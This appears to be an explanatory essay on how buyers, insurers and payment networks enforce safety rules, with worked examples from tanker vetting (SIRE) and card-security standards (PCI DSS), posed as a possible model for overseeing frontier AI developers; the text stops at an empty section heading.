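# When Buyers, Insurers and Payment Networks Can Enforce Safety Rules on an Industry, and Whether They Could for Frontier AI

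## How buyers, insurers and payment networks come to enforce safety rules

Private enforcement means making a company follow safety rules through contract terms, prices or refusal of business, without an order from a public authority. In a typical refusal in the oil trade, a shipowner offers a tanker to an oil company that has a cargo to move. The oil company's staff read a recent inspection report, see that a fire pump does not work and that the officers have little experience on that type of ship, and turn the tanker down. No court has ruled and no government inspector has detained the vessel, but it earns nothing while it waits. The owner can fix the pump, change the officers, arrange a new inspection and offer the ship again, or look for a less strict customer. Whether the refusal makes the ship safer depends largely on how many such customers exist.

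The oil company is a commercial counterparty of the shipowner, meaning a firm that an operator needs to do business with, such as a customer, insurer, payment network, supplier or investor. Counterparties have enforced safety rules in several industries, and writers on AI policy now ask whether they could do the same for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks this about insurers, but the question applies equally to AI developers' customers, suppliers and investors.

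A public regulator acts on legal authority, whatever its place in the market, while a counterparty can only withhold its own business. Their daily work can still look similar. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, notes that public agencies put more resources into monitoring than into writing rules and filing lawsuits, and monitoring is the part of their work that private firms most closely match.

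Van Loo sorts private enforcement by how much the law encourages or requires it. Independent enforcement comes from self-interest alone, as when a bank inspects the land that secures a loan to check that the borrower is not releasing hazardous chemicals there. In encouraged enforcement, lawmakers change a firm's incentives without requiring it to act. For example, a drug company that is liable for its ingredient supplier's violations has a reason to audit the supplier. In mandated enforcement, the government orders a firm to police others, as when American agencies required BP to audit the operators of offshore platforms, and American Express to monitor debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices. These orders bind the enforcer rather than the operator. Most of Van Loo's case studies are mandated, so they are better evidence of how a refusal works than of why a firm would choose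 to refuse unprompted.

Voluntary industry codes don't cut violators off from business. A member that breaks the code but keeps its customers, insurance and bank loses at most some reputation. Certification can be just as weak when nobody acts on the certificate. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to submit reports from an outside auditor on its privacy practices. Van Loo recounts that PricewaterhouseCoopers, in its 2018 report, described Facebook's requirements for app developers by referring to the company's own published policies. The auditor's main sanction was to withhold its signature, and Facebook could then have hired another auditor. A certificate gains force when a buyer or an insurer makes it a condition of doing business.

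### Four industries and four conditions

In tanker vetting, the practice in the opening example, oil companies check a tanker before they charter it or let it load at their terminals. They share inspection reports, so an owner can lose several customers over one bad report.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require merchants that handle card data to meet a common security standard. They enforce it mainly through the bank that processes a merchant's payments. The bank can pass penalties on to the merchant and eventually close its account.

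Owners of nuclear plants buy cover from specialist insurers, whose engineers inspect the plants. Some of these insurers are mutuals, owned by their policyholders, who share the losses and surpluses. An accident at one plant therefore costs the owners of other plants money.

Shipowners carry liability insurance for oil pollution, injured crew and damaged cargo, mostly from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Ports and charterers commonly ask for proof of cover, so a ship that the clubs turn away has trouble trading.

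Enforcement in these industries seems to depend on four conditions:

- Concentrated leverage: the counterparties willing to act control business that the operator cannot replace.
- Observable compliance: a counterparty can tell, at tolerable cost, whether the operator follows the rules.
- Shared loss exposure: the enforcer, or the operator's peers, pay when the operator has an accident.
- Credible exclusion: operators believe that counterparties will refuse a violator and that the violator will find no adequate substitute.

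Two inequalities show how the conditions fit together. They are an illustration made for this text, not a result from the literature, and the numbers are invented. An operator complies when

p × q × s × V ≥ C

where p is the chance that a counterparty sees a violation, q is the chance that refusal follows, s is the share of the operator's profit V that depends on the refusing parties, and C is the cost of compliance. An enforcer acts when

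expected loss avoided ≥ cost of inspection + business given up

Suppose that p = 0.5, q = 0.8, s = 0.9 and V = 100. The operator expects to lose 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 36 by breaking the rules. Compliance costs 20, so the operator complies. If the refusing parties account for only a fifth of the profit, s falls to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 8, and breaking the rules becomes more profitable than complying. With p and q unchanged, the refusing parties need to control at least half of the profit before the operator complies. Because the terms multiply, a high value for one can offset a low value for another only up to a point. At s = 0.2, even certain detection followed by certain refusal raises the expected loss only to 20, which equals the cost of compliance.

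An enforcer may have too little incentive to enforce a safety rule even when operators seem to have enough incentive to comply. Suppose that a badly run tanker has a 2 per cent chance of a spill that costs 1,000, that an inspection costs 5, and that a safe ship costs 10 more to hire. An oil company that would bear the whole cost of the spill can avoid an expected loss of 20 by spending 15, so it inspects the tanker and refuses to hire it. If the company would bear only half the cost, its expected loss is 10, which is less than the 15 it would spend to avoid it, so it hires the badly run tanker.

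Concentrated leverage raises s. Observable compliance raises p and lowers the enforcer's cost of inspection. Shared loss exposure raises the loss that an enforcer avoids by acting, which affects the operator only indirectly, through a higher q. Credible exclusion mostly affects q as operators judge it. It also affects s, because an operator with a good outside option (the best alternative left to it after a refusal) loses less profit when a counterparty walks away. If an insurer charges a violator more instead of refusing cover, the surcharge replaces s × V. The operator's own reasons for care, such as fear of lawsuits or of damage to its property, reduce C, and an operator will take a precaution without enforcement if it pays for itself.

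### When third parties can prevent misconduct

The legal theory started from compulsion. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not themselves commit the misconduct but could have disrupted it by withholding their cooperation. His examples include the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent client. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four criteria that Kraakman set for such liability:

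- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeepers can and will prevent misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman wrote for lawmakers who were weighing a new liability, so his criteria do not carry over directly to firms that act of their own accord. His criterion on private incentives assumes that they are absent, whereas shared loss exposure supplies them. A counterparty that already stands to pay for an accident has an incentive to prevent it, so the case for compelling it is weaker. The other two criteria about gatekeepers carry over better. A gatekeeper who stops misconduct whatever the wrongdoer's market alternatives has both concentrated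 leverage and credible exclusion, and detection at reasonable cost is close to observable compliance. Kraakman also counted a drawback that the inequalities leave out, the friction that gatekeeping creates between gatekeepers and innocent parties.

Kraakman, as summarised by Zittrain, distinguished several roles for a gatekeeper. Whistleblowers alert the authorities. Bouncers refuse to deal with parties who look bad by some simple measure. Chaperones have a deep, continuing relationship with a client, and can watch and influence its conduct in more complicated ways. An oil company that rejects a ship for one voyage is close to a bouncer, and an insurer whose engineers return to the same nuclear plant every year is closer to a chaperone. The difference matters for p because a bouncer needs a test that an outsider can apply quickly, while a chaperone can judge things that no checklist captures,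 though at greater expense and only with the client's cooperation.

According to *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), American courts and legislatures shielded technology platforms from liability partly because they speculated that the market gave platforms enough reason to police bad actors. Platforms now escape almost all liability for harms that include the sale of deadly products. A platform that can expel a dangerous seller may still not satisfy the enforcer's inequality, because if it pays nothing when the product kills someone, it avoids only a small loss by expelling the seller and gives up the seller's fees.

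### Insurers and moral hazard

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can reduce moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss, and can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. Much of the economic literature expects the opposite, that moral hazard will make insured conduct less safe. The Cato Institute's condensed version of the article explains why insurers have an incentive to promote safety. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every covered loss that the customer prevents. Competition adds an incentive before the sale, because an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can win the customer by requiring it and cutting the premium by more than the precaution costs.

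The insurers' tools act on different terms of the inequality. Lengthy application forms and site surveys raise p, as do the engineers whom pollution insurers send to see how a landfill is built and how the waste goes into it. Premiums that vary with a customer's precautions let the customer weigh the cost of each measure against the saving on premiums. Checking every application is expensive, so an insurer may accept the answers as given and investigate closely only the customers who later make a claim. If it finds a material falsehood on which it relied, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. That prospect makes applicants more truthful at a fraction of the cost of checking them all, but it doesn't prevent the accident that exposes the falsehood.

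Insurers can also pay for precautions that benefit others besides the customer who takes them. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police recover a stolen car. The device deters thieves in general, so other car owners benefit too, and an individual owner has too little reason to buy one. An insurer that covers many of those owners gets part of that shared benefit. Insurers commonly give 20 per cent discounts for cars with the device.

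Exposure to loss is not enough to make an insurer enforce safety rules. If manufacturers were not liable for product accidents, the victims' health and life insurers would pay for the injuries and so be fully exposed to the loss. But these insurers rarely know which products their customers buy or how carefully they use them, and they often cover whole groups without gathering details on each person, so they neither reward safe purchases nor penalise dangerous ones. A manufacturer's liability insurer, by contrast, covers one company at a time and asks how it designs, inspects and tests its products. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay whether or not it was careless, puts the loss on the insurer that can do something about it. In the terms used above, the rule moves the exposure to a party with a higher p.

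Much of their case rests on incentives and on examples of what insurers do. Their strongest evidence of fewer accidents comes from workers' compensation, the compulsory American insurance for injuries at work. Insurers adjust each employer's premiums to its injury record, and some direct evidence links this practice to safer workplaces, especially at larger firms. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses more than offset the moral hazard that the cover creates. Trout writes that it is agreed that this sometimes happens, but not how often, how strongly or under what conditions. The legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz have collected cases in which insurers failed to achieve it.

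### Whether a threat to refuse is believable

An enforcer may gain a lot from threatening operators but little from carrying out the threat. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, draws on earlier work with Arlen to describe this problem inside a firm. If a firm is strictly liable for what its employees do, a credible threat to investigate them would deter misconduct. But once misconduct has happened, an investigation brings the firm only expense and a greater risk of liability. Employees can work this out, so they discount the threat unless something commits the firm to it, such as a reputation for following through. Counterparties are in a different legal position, but the same reasoning applies to a card network that would lose a large merchant's fees or an insurer that would lose its biggest premium. Operators will estimate q from what the enforcer would lose by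 refusing them at the time, whatever the contract says.

An enforcer's power depends partly on who pays whom. A company under audit pays its auditor and can take the work elsewhere, which in Van Loo's account weakens the auditor. The large firms Van Loo studies are usually customers of the businesses they police, or at least crucial partners, and their main sanction is to stop dealing with those businesses. An operator pays its insurer, as it pays its auditor, and can switch to a rival. An insurer has a buyer's kind of power only when the operator cannot trade without cover and rival insurers would ask for the same precautions.

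Central institutions can lack that power too. Traders formed the New York Stock Exchange partly to shut out unreliable and unscrupulous brokers, yet Van Loo observes that stock exchanges were not gatekeepers for most of American history. Even in New York, most trades took place outside the exchange, in brokers' offices, coffee houses and the street, where brokers it had shut out could keep trading.

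## Concentrated leverage: how oil companies vet tankers

The New York Stock Exchange had little concentrated leverage, because the brokers it shut out could replace the business they lost there. In the operator's inequality, leverage sets s, the share of profit that depends on the refusing parties. Written out,

s = (V − W) / V

where V is the profit that the operator earns when everyone deals with it, and W is the profit it could still earn after the refusals, once it has looked for other work.

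A buyer's market share is a poor guide to s because it measures what the operator earns from that buyer now, not what it would lose if the buyer left. Suppose a tanker earns a profit of 100 a year, 40 of it from one large oil company. If that company stops hiring the ship and other charterers fill the same days at slightly lower rates, bringing in 36, the tanker still earns 96 and s is only 0.04. Now suppose ten small charterers provide 8 each. If all ten read the same bad inspection report and turn the ship away, and its other customers have no extra cargo to offer, W falls to 20 and s is 0.8. Together, the small charterers have more leverage than the large one because they act on the same information.

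Testing for leverage in any industry means counting the counterparties that would refuse to deal with an operator, checking whether they would refuse over the same fault at about the same time, and estimating what the operator could earn from everyone else. That estimate depends on how long the operator has to adjust. A rejected tanker may lie idle for a week, but the first week's loss overstates the leverage because within a year the owner can find new customers, move the ship to another region or sell it to someone who trades there.

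### From an inspection request to a shared report

Oil companies set up the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF) in 1970, after accidents that included the wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967. OCIMF's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists 111 member companies in 42 countries. OCIMF launched the Ship Inspection Report programme (SIRE), a shared database of tanker inspections, in 1993 in response to concern about substandard ships. The current version, SIRE 2.0, replaced a paper-based one on 2 September 2024, according to Marine Link's *OCIMF Celebrates First Anniversary of Ship Inspection Report Program* (2025).

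The rules in OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0* (2023) and the explanations on OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0* web page describe an inspection as follows:

1. The ship's operator requests an inspection and nominates one or more oil companies to commission it. An oil company cannot file the request, but it can tell the operator to file one that nominates only that company.
2. The oil company accepts, declines or ignores the request. If it does not answer within 72 hours, the request passes to the next company on the operator's list.
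3. The company that accepts picks a named inspector. Its own staff must make this choice.
4. The operator uploads certificates, photographs and a questionnaire about the ship's recent history. OCIMF's software uses the operator's answers to compile a set of questions for that ship.
5. The inspector examines the hull, machinery and equipment, interviews the crew, watches them at work and discusses any negative findings with the master.
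6. The oil company checks the draft and releases it to the operator, who has 14 days to comment. The report then enters the database, where other companies can buy it for 12 months.

Some questions come up at every inspection, so a crew can prepare for them, but others rotate unpredictably. The inspector enters the answers on a tablet that also records the time of each finding, the ship's position at the start and end of the visit, and how many steps the inspector took on board, so a report from someone who barely left the ship's office would stand out.

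Operators choose which oil companies to nominate and might look for a lenient one, but several rules make that harder. The oil company should not assign an inspector who has a known conflict of interest with the operator, or who did more than a quarter of their inspections in the past year on that operator's ships. An operator cannot request a new inspection until the last report has come out or the oil company has withdrawn it, and must give a reason for any request within 30 days of the last inspection. If a master stops an inspection partway through, the inspector must submit whatever is complete. An operator can still nominate a company with a reputation for mild reports, but other charterers can see which company commissioned a report and discount it.

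### Why companies share reports but decide alone

According to OCIMF, inspectors carried out 24,447 SIRE inspections on 10,039 ships in 2025, and companies and other recipients bought 181,523 reports on ships. That is about 2.4 inspections per ship and 7.4 purchases per inspection. OCIMF's web page lists a price of £47 a report for members and £58 for others who qualify, such as terminal operators and oil traders that regularly charter ships. Government bodies that supervise ship safety pay nothing.

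Sharing inspection reports spares crews from showing the same pumps to one inspector after another. It also makes it worthwhile for more companies to refuse a bad ship. In the earlier tanker example, a badly run tanker brought an expected spill loss of 20, an inspection cost 5 and a safe ship cost 10 more to hire. A company that would bear 60 per cent of the spill loss has an expected loss of 12. If it had to commission its own inspection, enforcement would cost it 15, so it would hire the bad ship. If it can buy someone else's report for 0.1, enforcement costs 10.1, so it refuses. Each company that refuses as a result adds its cargoes to the business that the shipowner stands to lose, which raises s.

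Each company decides for itself whether to hire a ship. OCIMF does not rank ships, take part in vetting decisions or tell companies how often to have a ship inspected. The companies that buy a report judge it by their own criteria. According to *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers*, vetting also covers the owner's profile, the ship's history and its record in government port inspections.

Competition law largely explains this division. Oil companies are rivals that hire from the same pool of ships. If they agreed among themselves which ships to reject, they could use safety as a cover for pushing down freight rates or punishing an owner who asked too much. OCIMF has therefore filed guidelines for the programme with the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission, and these limit who may receive reports. Recipients may not pass a report on to third parties. OCIMF also cites antitrust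 rules as its reason for leaving the oil company and the ship's operator to settle the cost of an inspection between themselves.

Separate decisions weaken leverage, because a ship that one charterer rejects can carry cargo for another. Suppose ten equal customers each have an even chance of rejecting a ship over a certain defect. If their judgments are unrelated, about five will still take the ship, and they may have enough cargo to keep it busy. If they all apply much the same standard, there is about an even chance that all ten will reject it, and otherwise all ten will accept it. The average number of refusals is five in both cases, but the owner has more to fear in the second, because the ship could be left with no customers. A common set of questions and a common report make the second case more likely, even without an agreement between charterers.

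Tanker owners appear to consider the reports hard to do without. In *Navigating the Human Factor*, a student thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Montenegro and Nylund write that the industry has seen SIRE as "a ticket to trade" since its launch. This is evidence of opinion, and data on how many ships were rejected and what they earned afterwards would better show how much owners need the reports.

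### What a charterer stands to lose

A badly run tanker can contaminate or lose the cargo, or deliver it late. A fire at the berth can damage the oil company's terminal and keep other ships from docking there. A spill brings claims for damages and associates the company with the pollution. *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* traces vetting to the risk of spills, which led oil and chemical companies to examine the ships they chartered in order to limit their liability and protect their reputations.

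The shipowner usually pays first for a spill, so a charterer's decision to refuse a ship depends only partly on its own legal exposure. It also depends on what else the charterer owns. An international oil company with terminals, filling stations and a familiar brand can lose far more from one accident than a small trading firm that buys a cargo, sells it within weeks and owns nothing on the coast. Both can buy the same report on a ship, but the trading firm has less reason to act on it by turning down a cheap one. The companies that refuse a ship are therefore likely to be those with the most to lose, and the shipowner's W comes from those that still hire it.

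### Evidence from casualties and spills

OCIMF says it has no doubt that better-informed vetting is improving the quality of ships, but it offers no comparison with unvetted ships. Such a comparison is difficult because the two groups differ from the start. An owner who wants to work for demanding oil companies probably maintains the ship better anyway, which would make vetting look more effective than it is. If oil companies ask for more inspections of ships that worry them, that would make vetting look less effective than it is.

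In *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, Knapp and Franses (2008) tried to separate the effect of vetting inspections from that of port state control, in which governments inspect foreign ships in their ports. They modelled the probability that a ship has a very serious, serious or less serious casualty. Their port variables included which regime inspected the ship, the time between inspections, the number of deficiencies and whether inspectors detained it. Without that separation, a model could credit an oil company's inspector with repairs that a port authority had ordered. Even a model with all these variables cannot fully correct for an owner's unrecorded habits, such as how willingly the owner pays for spare parts.

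Port inspections leave gaps that vetting might fill. TradeWinds reports that a later study, co-written by Knapp, found that more than 70 per cent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no port state inspection that year. The figure covers all ships, not only tankers, and is hard to interpret without knowing how many accident-free ships also went uninspected. If that share was also about 70 per cent, the lack of an inspection would not indicate a higher risk. The researchers mainly proposed better targeting of inspections, which they estimated could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

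The longest record of outcomes comes from ITOPF, a non-profit body that represents most of the world's tanker owners. It has counted tanker spills since 1970, using shipping publications, insurers, owners and visits by its own staff (Our World in Data, *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s*). ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* excludes spills caused by acts of war. ITOPF (2026) recorded six spills of more than 7 tonnes in 2025, which released about 4,000 tonnes of oil in total. Such spills have averaged seven a year this decade, compared with 6.3 in the 2010s. A year earlier, ITOPF put the fall since the 1970s at more than 90 per cent, which implies that the 1970s average was above 70 a year.

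Vetting cannot explain all of that fall, which began before SIRE was introduced in 1993. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, the United States required double hulls on new tankers and made shipowners liable for larger sums, and international rules on double hulls followed. A grounding that would have opened a cargo tank on a single-hulled tanker may breach only the outer hull of a double-hulled one. Governments also expanded port inspections. Vetting and these other changes affected much the same ships in the same years, so it is impossible to tell from a worldwide count of spills how much each contributed.

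The recent figures can't show whether SIRE 2.0 works either. ITOPF (2025) counted ten spills of more than 7 tonnes in 2024, the year SIRE 2.0 launched, and there were six in 2025. But if spills happen independently at an average of seven a year, chance will produce between three and twelve in most years. The difference between this decade's average and the last decade's is also too small to show that tankers have become less safe.

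### Buyers who do not ask for a report

SIRE is voluntary, so a cargo owner who does not care about inspection reports can hire a ship without one. OCIMF's membership list does not show who these cargo owners are, because membership does not oblige a company to reject any particular ship. The list includes large Chinese and Indian buyers such as Unipec, PetroChina and Reliance. When a company buys oil on delivered terms, the seller hires the tanker, and the buyer can vet it only when it arrives at the terminal.

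The trade in sanctioned oil gives a rough idea of how large a second market can become. Ships aged 20 years or more make up 18 to 22 per cent of tanker capacity, according to figures from the shipping association BIMCO in Marine Link's *BIMCO Sees Strong Crude Tanker Market, Flags Recycling Risk* (2026). Sanctioned ships make up 29 per cent of this older capacity among crude tankers and 59 per cent among product tankers, which carry refined fuels. Old sanctioned ships alone therefore account for roughly 5 to 6 per cent of all crude tanker capacity and 11 to 13 per cent of product tanker capacity. These figures cover sanctioned ships rather than ships without SIRE reports, and some of the ships also sail without mainstream insurance, which is a separate problem. But they show that a sizeable fleet can exist outside the trade of the large Western oil companies.

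Such a market raises W in the operator's inequality and so lowers s. The numbers below use the earlier values of p = 0.5, q = 0.8, V = 100 and C = 20.

| Profit available from buyers who do not ask (W) | s | Expected loss from breaking the rules | Does the owner comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 36 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.5 | 20 | Only just |
| 70 | 0.3 | 12 | No |

The inspectors are equally good and the oil companies equally strict in the first and last rows. If owners can earn as much in the second market as in the first, s falls to zero and no amount of inspection changes their choice.

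Governments can reach further into that market than oil companies can. Western governments had put more than 1,400 ships on their sanctions lists by the end of 2025, according to gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures, and the Limits of Maritime Visibility*. It cites David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, as saying that a ship's ability to carry Russian oil falls by about 73 per cent once it is listed. O'Sullivan helps to run the policy he was describing, and his figure measures carrying capacity rather than profit. Still, a listing can take business away from a ship in that market, where an oil company's refusal would have no effect because the company was never a customer.

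Owners whose ships need the most work have the most reason to move to the second market. An old tanker costs more to bring up to standard and has fewer years left to earn the money back. Vetting can therefore make the ships that serve careful buyers safer while some of the worst ships keep operating elsewhere with the same risk of a spill. BIMCO expects restrictions on the sale of sanctioned ships to limit scrapping, which would keep some of these tankers afloat for longer.

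## Observable compliance: how card networks police data security

Observable compliance, which determines p (the chance that a counterparty sees a violation), is harder to achieve in card security than in tanker vetting. An oil company's inspector can ask a tanker's crew to start the fire pump and watch whether water comes out. But a retailer may encrypt every card number on the systems an inspector samples and still have a forgotten server through which thieves get in a month later.

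A counterparty might want to know whether an operator follows a rule on the day of the inspection, whether it follows the rule for the rest of the year, and whether following the rule makes an accident less likely. Each question has its own test. If an inspection measures compliance on the day, two competent inspectors who visit separately should reach the same verdict. If compliance lasts, a surprise visit between inspections should give the same result as the scheduled one. If the rule lowers risk, operators that follow it should have fewer accidents than otherwise similar operators that don't. A rule can pass the first two tests and fail the third. For example, a shop can easily prove that it has fitted a certain lock to its front door, and the lock will still be there next month, but it won't prevent burglaries if burglars come in through the window.

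With the earlier numbers (q = 0.8, s = 0.9, V = 100 and C = 20), a violator expects to lose 72 if the inspection catches every violation (p = 1). If it misses half of them, p is 0.5 and the expected loss is 36, which is still more than the 20 it costs to comply. But if a violation is also present on the day of the visit only half the time, because operators tidy up beforehand or let things slip afterwards, p falls to 0.25 and the expected loss to 18, less than the cost of complying. The operator stops complying once p drops below about 0.28. A second inspector could raise the chance of catching a violation that is always present from 0.5 to 0.75, but not if both inspectors use the same checklist and have the same blind spot, because they will then miss the same violations.

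### From the card network to the shop

The card networks share a rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 main requirements, on matters such as encrypting stored card data, restricting access to it and testing the network for weaknesses. The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the standard, and the networks enforce it. Version 4.0 took effect in April 2024, and organisations had until 31 March 2025 to comply, according to Verizon. The current version, 4.0.1, corrects and clarifies the text without adding or deleting any requirements, according to the council's *Just Published*. The council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited comments on the current version until 20 July 2026.

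Visa and Mastercard mostly deal with banks rather than shops. The issuer is the bank that gives a customer the card, and the acquirer is the bank that processes the merchant's payments. The networks reach the merchant through the acquirer:

1. The network makes the acquirer answer for its merchants. Under Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, the acquirer is responsible for the merchant's compliance, and the merchant must comply at all times.
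2. The acquirer writes the standard into its contract with the merchant, often with a clause that makes the merchant repay any penalty.
3. The merchant goes through a yearly check, which is stricter for merchants that take more card payments.
4. The acquirer reviews the result and, for larger merchants, reports to Mastercard every six months.
5. If the merchant falls short, the network charges the acquirer, which tries to recover the money from the merchant.

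Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) divides merchants into four levels. A merchant that Visa places in one of the top three levels has the same level under Mastercard's rules.

| Level | Mastercard and Maestro payments a year | Yearly check | Does Mastercard require proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment by an approved outside assessor or a certified internal one | Yes |
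| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Self-assessment, with an assessor's help for some types of business | Yes |
| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million | Self-assessment | No |
| 4 | All others | Optional self-assessment | No, unless the law does |

The levels keep checking affordable by focusing it on the merchants where a theft would expose the most cards. Small merchants mostly assess themselves, and their answers are about as reliable as those on insurers' security questionnaires.

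Mastercard can charge an acquirer up to $25,000 for a Level 1 or Level 2 merchant's first violation in a calendar year, rising to $200,000 for the fourth. Four violations at the maximum come to $375,000, or about 6 cents a payment for a merchant that takes 6 million payments. If fixing its security would cost more than that, these charges alone give a merchant little financial reason to do so, although Mastercard's rules also allow for termination of the merchant.

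Card networks charge larger sums after a theft. Mastercard can recover costs from the responsible acquirer and compensate other banks for their losses. It can also move a merchant of any size to Level 1 after a breach. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) gives merchants and banks three days to report a suspected breach and lets Visa order an investigation by an approved forensic firm. Visa can charge a bank up to $100,000 per incident for failures such as missing a deadline.

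Mastercard also runs MATCH Pro, a shared database of merchants whose acquirers have dropped them. When either side ends the relationship, the acquirer has five days to list the merchant if it has reason to believe one of a set of conditions applies. A merchant cannot avoid a listing by quitting first, because its own notice to leave also triggers this duty. The Green Sheet lists non-compliance with PCI DSS as reason code 12. Every acquirer must search the database before it signs a merchant. The software compares names, addresses, tax numbers and owners' details with entries from the past five years. It also matches names that sound alike, so a merchant that reopens the same shop under a new name may still be caught.

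The list passes one bank's knowledge to all the others, much as a shared inspection report does for tankers, but in far less detail. An acquirer learns that another bank reported a merchant and why, and must then investigate for itself, though it may still sign the merchant. Some listings are wrong. The Green Sheet describes one that an acquirer withdrew after acknowledging that it had ended the relationship purely over reputation. Mastercard forbids acquirers to use the list as a collection tool and gives them 30 days to respond when a merchant asks to be removed.

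### How many organisations stay compliant

The longest series of results comes from Verizon's Payment Security Reports, which measure compliance at interim assessments. Organisations carry these out between their annual assessments, so the results come close to the surprise-visit test. According to Digital Transactions, 7.5 per cent of organisations were fully compliant in the 2013 report. The figure rose to 11.1 per cent in the 2014 report and 20 per cent in the next, then peaked at 55.4 per cent in 2016. PYMNTS's *Verizon* gives 52.5 per cent for 2017, and Security Management's *Payment Problems* gives 27.9 per cent for 2019, after three yearly falls in a row.

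Verizon's figures cover organisations that underwent assessments, not a random sample of merchants, so they are weak evidence about the small shops that only fill in a questionnaire. Some of the rise and fall may also reflect changes in which organisations took part. Full compliance varied widely by type of business. According to eWeek, Verizon's 2018 report put it at 77.8 per cent in IT services, 56.3 per cent in retail and 38.5 per cent in hospitality.

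Full compliance is also an all-or-nothing measure, so it can fall sharply when organisations become only slightly less likely to meet each requirement. If an organisation has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of the 12 requirements, independently of the others, it has a 54 per cent chance of meeting them all. If the chance for each requirement drops to 90 per cent, the chance of meeting all 12 drops to 28 per cent. The fall between 2016 and 2019 could therefore reflect a modest decline in security at many organisations, or a severe one at a few.

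Verizon has since put more weight on whether security practices last. Its *2024 Payment Security Report key insights* (2024) reports that 47.6 per cent of surveyed organisations had a "sustainable capability" for regular testing, and 52.4 per cent had one for maintaining secure systems. These figures are not comparable with the older series, because an organisation can be capable of keeping up its testing and still fail another requirement. But both sets of figures suggest that a merchant's certificate is a poor guide to its security practices months later.

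### Breaches at firms that had passed

Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for merchants, passed its assessment in April 2008. That same year, intruders planted software in its network that copied card data as payments went through. Target, the American retailer, received its certificate in September 2013, and thieves took the details of about 40 million cards from its tills between late November and mid-December. The grocery chain Hannaford Brothers received its validation one day after learning of an intrusion that had lasted two months, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

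The networks replied that such firms had not been compliant when they were breached. Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said in March 2009 that no company had yet turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant service providers that month. Following the same reasoning, Visa's rules now allow it to waive penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. This rightly gives merchants more reason to be secure than to hold a certificate, but a certified merchant may not learn whether it was secure until after a theft.

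Richey's claim is weaker evidence that the standard works than it sounds. Suppose PCI DSS did nothing to prevent theft, so thieves struck compliant and non-compliant firms equally often. If 80 per cent of firms would fail an interim assessment, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance that ten breached firms were all non-compliant. Forensic investigators also spend longer on a site than an assessor does on a routine visit, and they know there is something to find. With more than 200 detailed requirements to check, they will probably find at least one that the firm neglected, whether or not that lapse let the thieves in.

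Comparing breached firms with others is more useful. According to eWeek, Verizon found in 2010 that breached companies were far less likely to have complied. In Verizon's 2018 report, only 8.4 per cent of organisations with a confirmed breach had Requirement 10, on tracking and monitoring access, in place at the time. Of the organisations that Verizon assessed for 2017, 52.5 per cent complied fully, so at least that share met Requirement 10. The large gap suggests that monitoring helps, or that firms which monitor access are also careful in other ways. It probably overstates the benefit of monitoring, because investigators apply a stricter test after a theft and breached firms may differ from the assessed firms in size and trade.

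If Visa was right about the breached firms, the problem was instead their certification. Either the assessor missed an existing violation, or the firm fell out of compliance within months. If assessors miss violations, an inspection is unreliable even on the day, and more frequent visits would help only if the assessor looked in different places. If firms fall out of compliance afterwards, card networks need continuous monitoring, or at least visits that merchants cannot predict. According to Verizon, as reported by Digital Transactions, an assessment proves that the company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sites and systems that the assessor sampled, which leaves room for both problems.

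### Who chooses the assessor

A merchant picks and pays its own security assessor and can hire another one the next year, whereas a tanker's inspector is picked by the oil company. Shapira and Eckstein (2023) argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that companies do not necessarily want strict outside compliance advisers, and that advisers keep getting work by not being too hard on clients. The advisers rarely face lawsuits, even after huge failures. The article is about compliance advice in general, but a card-security assessor has the same kind of client and the same reason to keep it.

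Outside assessors need the Council's approval to stay in business, which limits how careless they can be. Mastercard recommends that merchants rotate individual assessors but does not require them to change firms. Its rules also let a Level 1 merchant have a certified employee do the assessment. An employee knows the systems better than an outside assessor does and can check them all year, but depends on the merchant for a salary.

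The rules are stricter after a breach. Visa will not accept a forensic firm that has worked for the merchant as an assessor, adviser or security contractor in the past three years, and the firm that investigates must send its findings directly to Visa. Mastercard bars anyone from editing the substance of the report or telling the investigator to withhold information. If an acquirer does not cooperate, Mastercard can assume that the missing information would have counted against the acquirer. The networks therefore get their best view of a merchant's security only after a suspected breach, once the harm has been done.

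### What a court may do to a penalty

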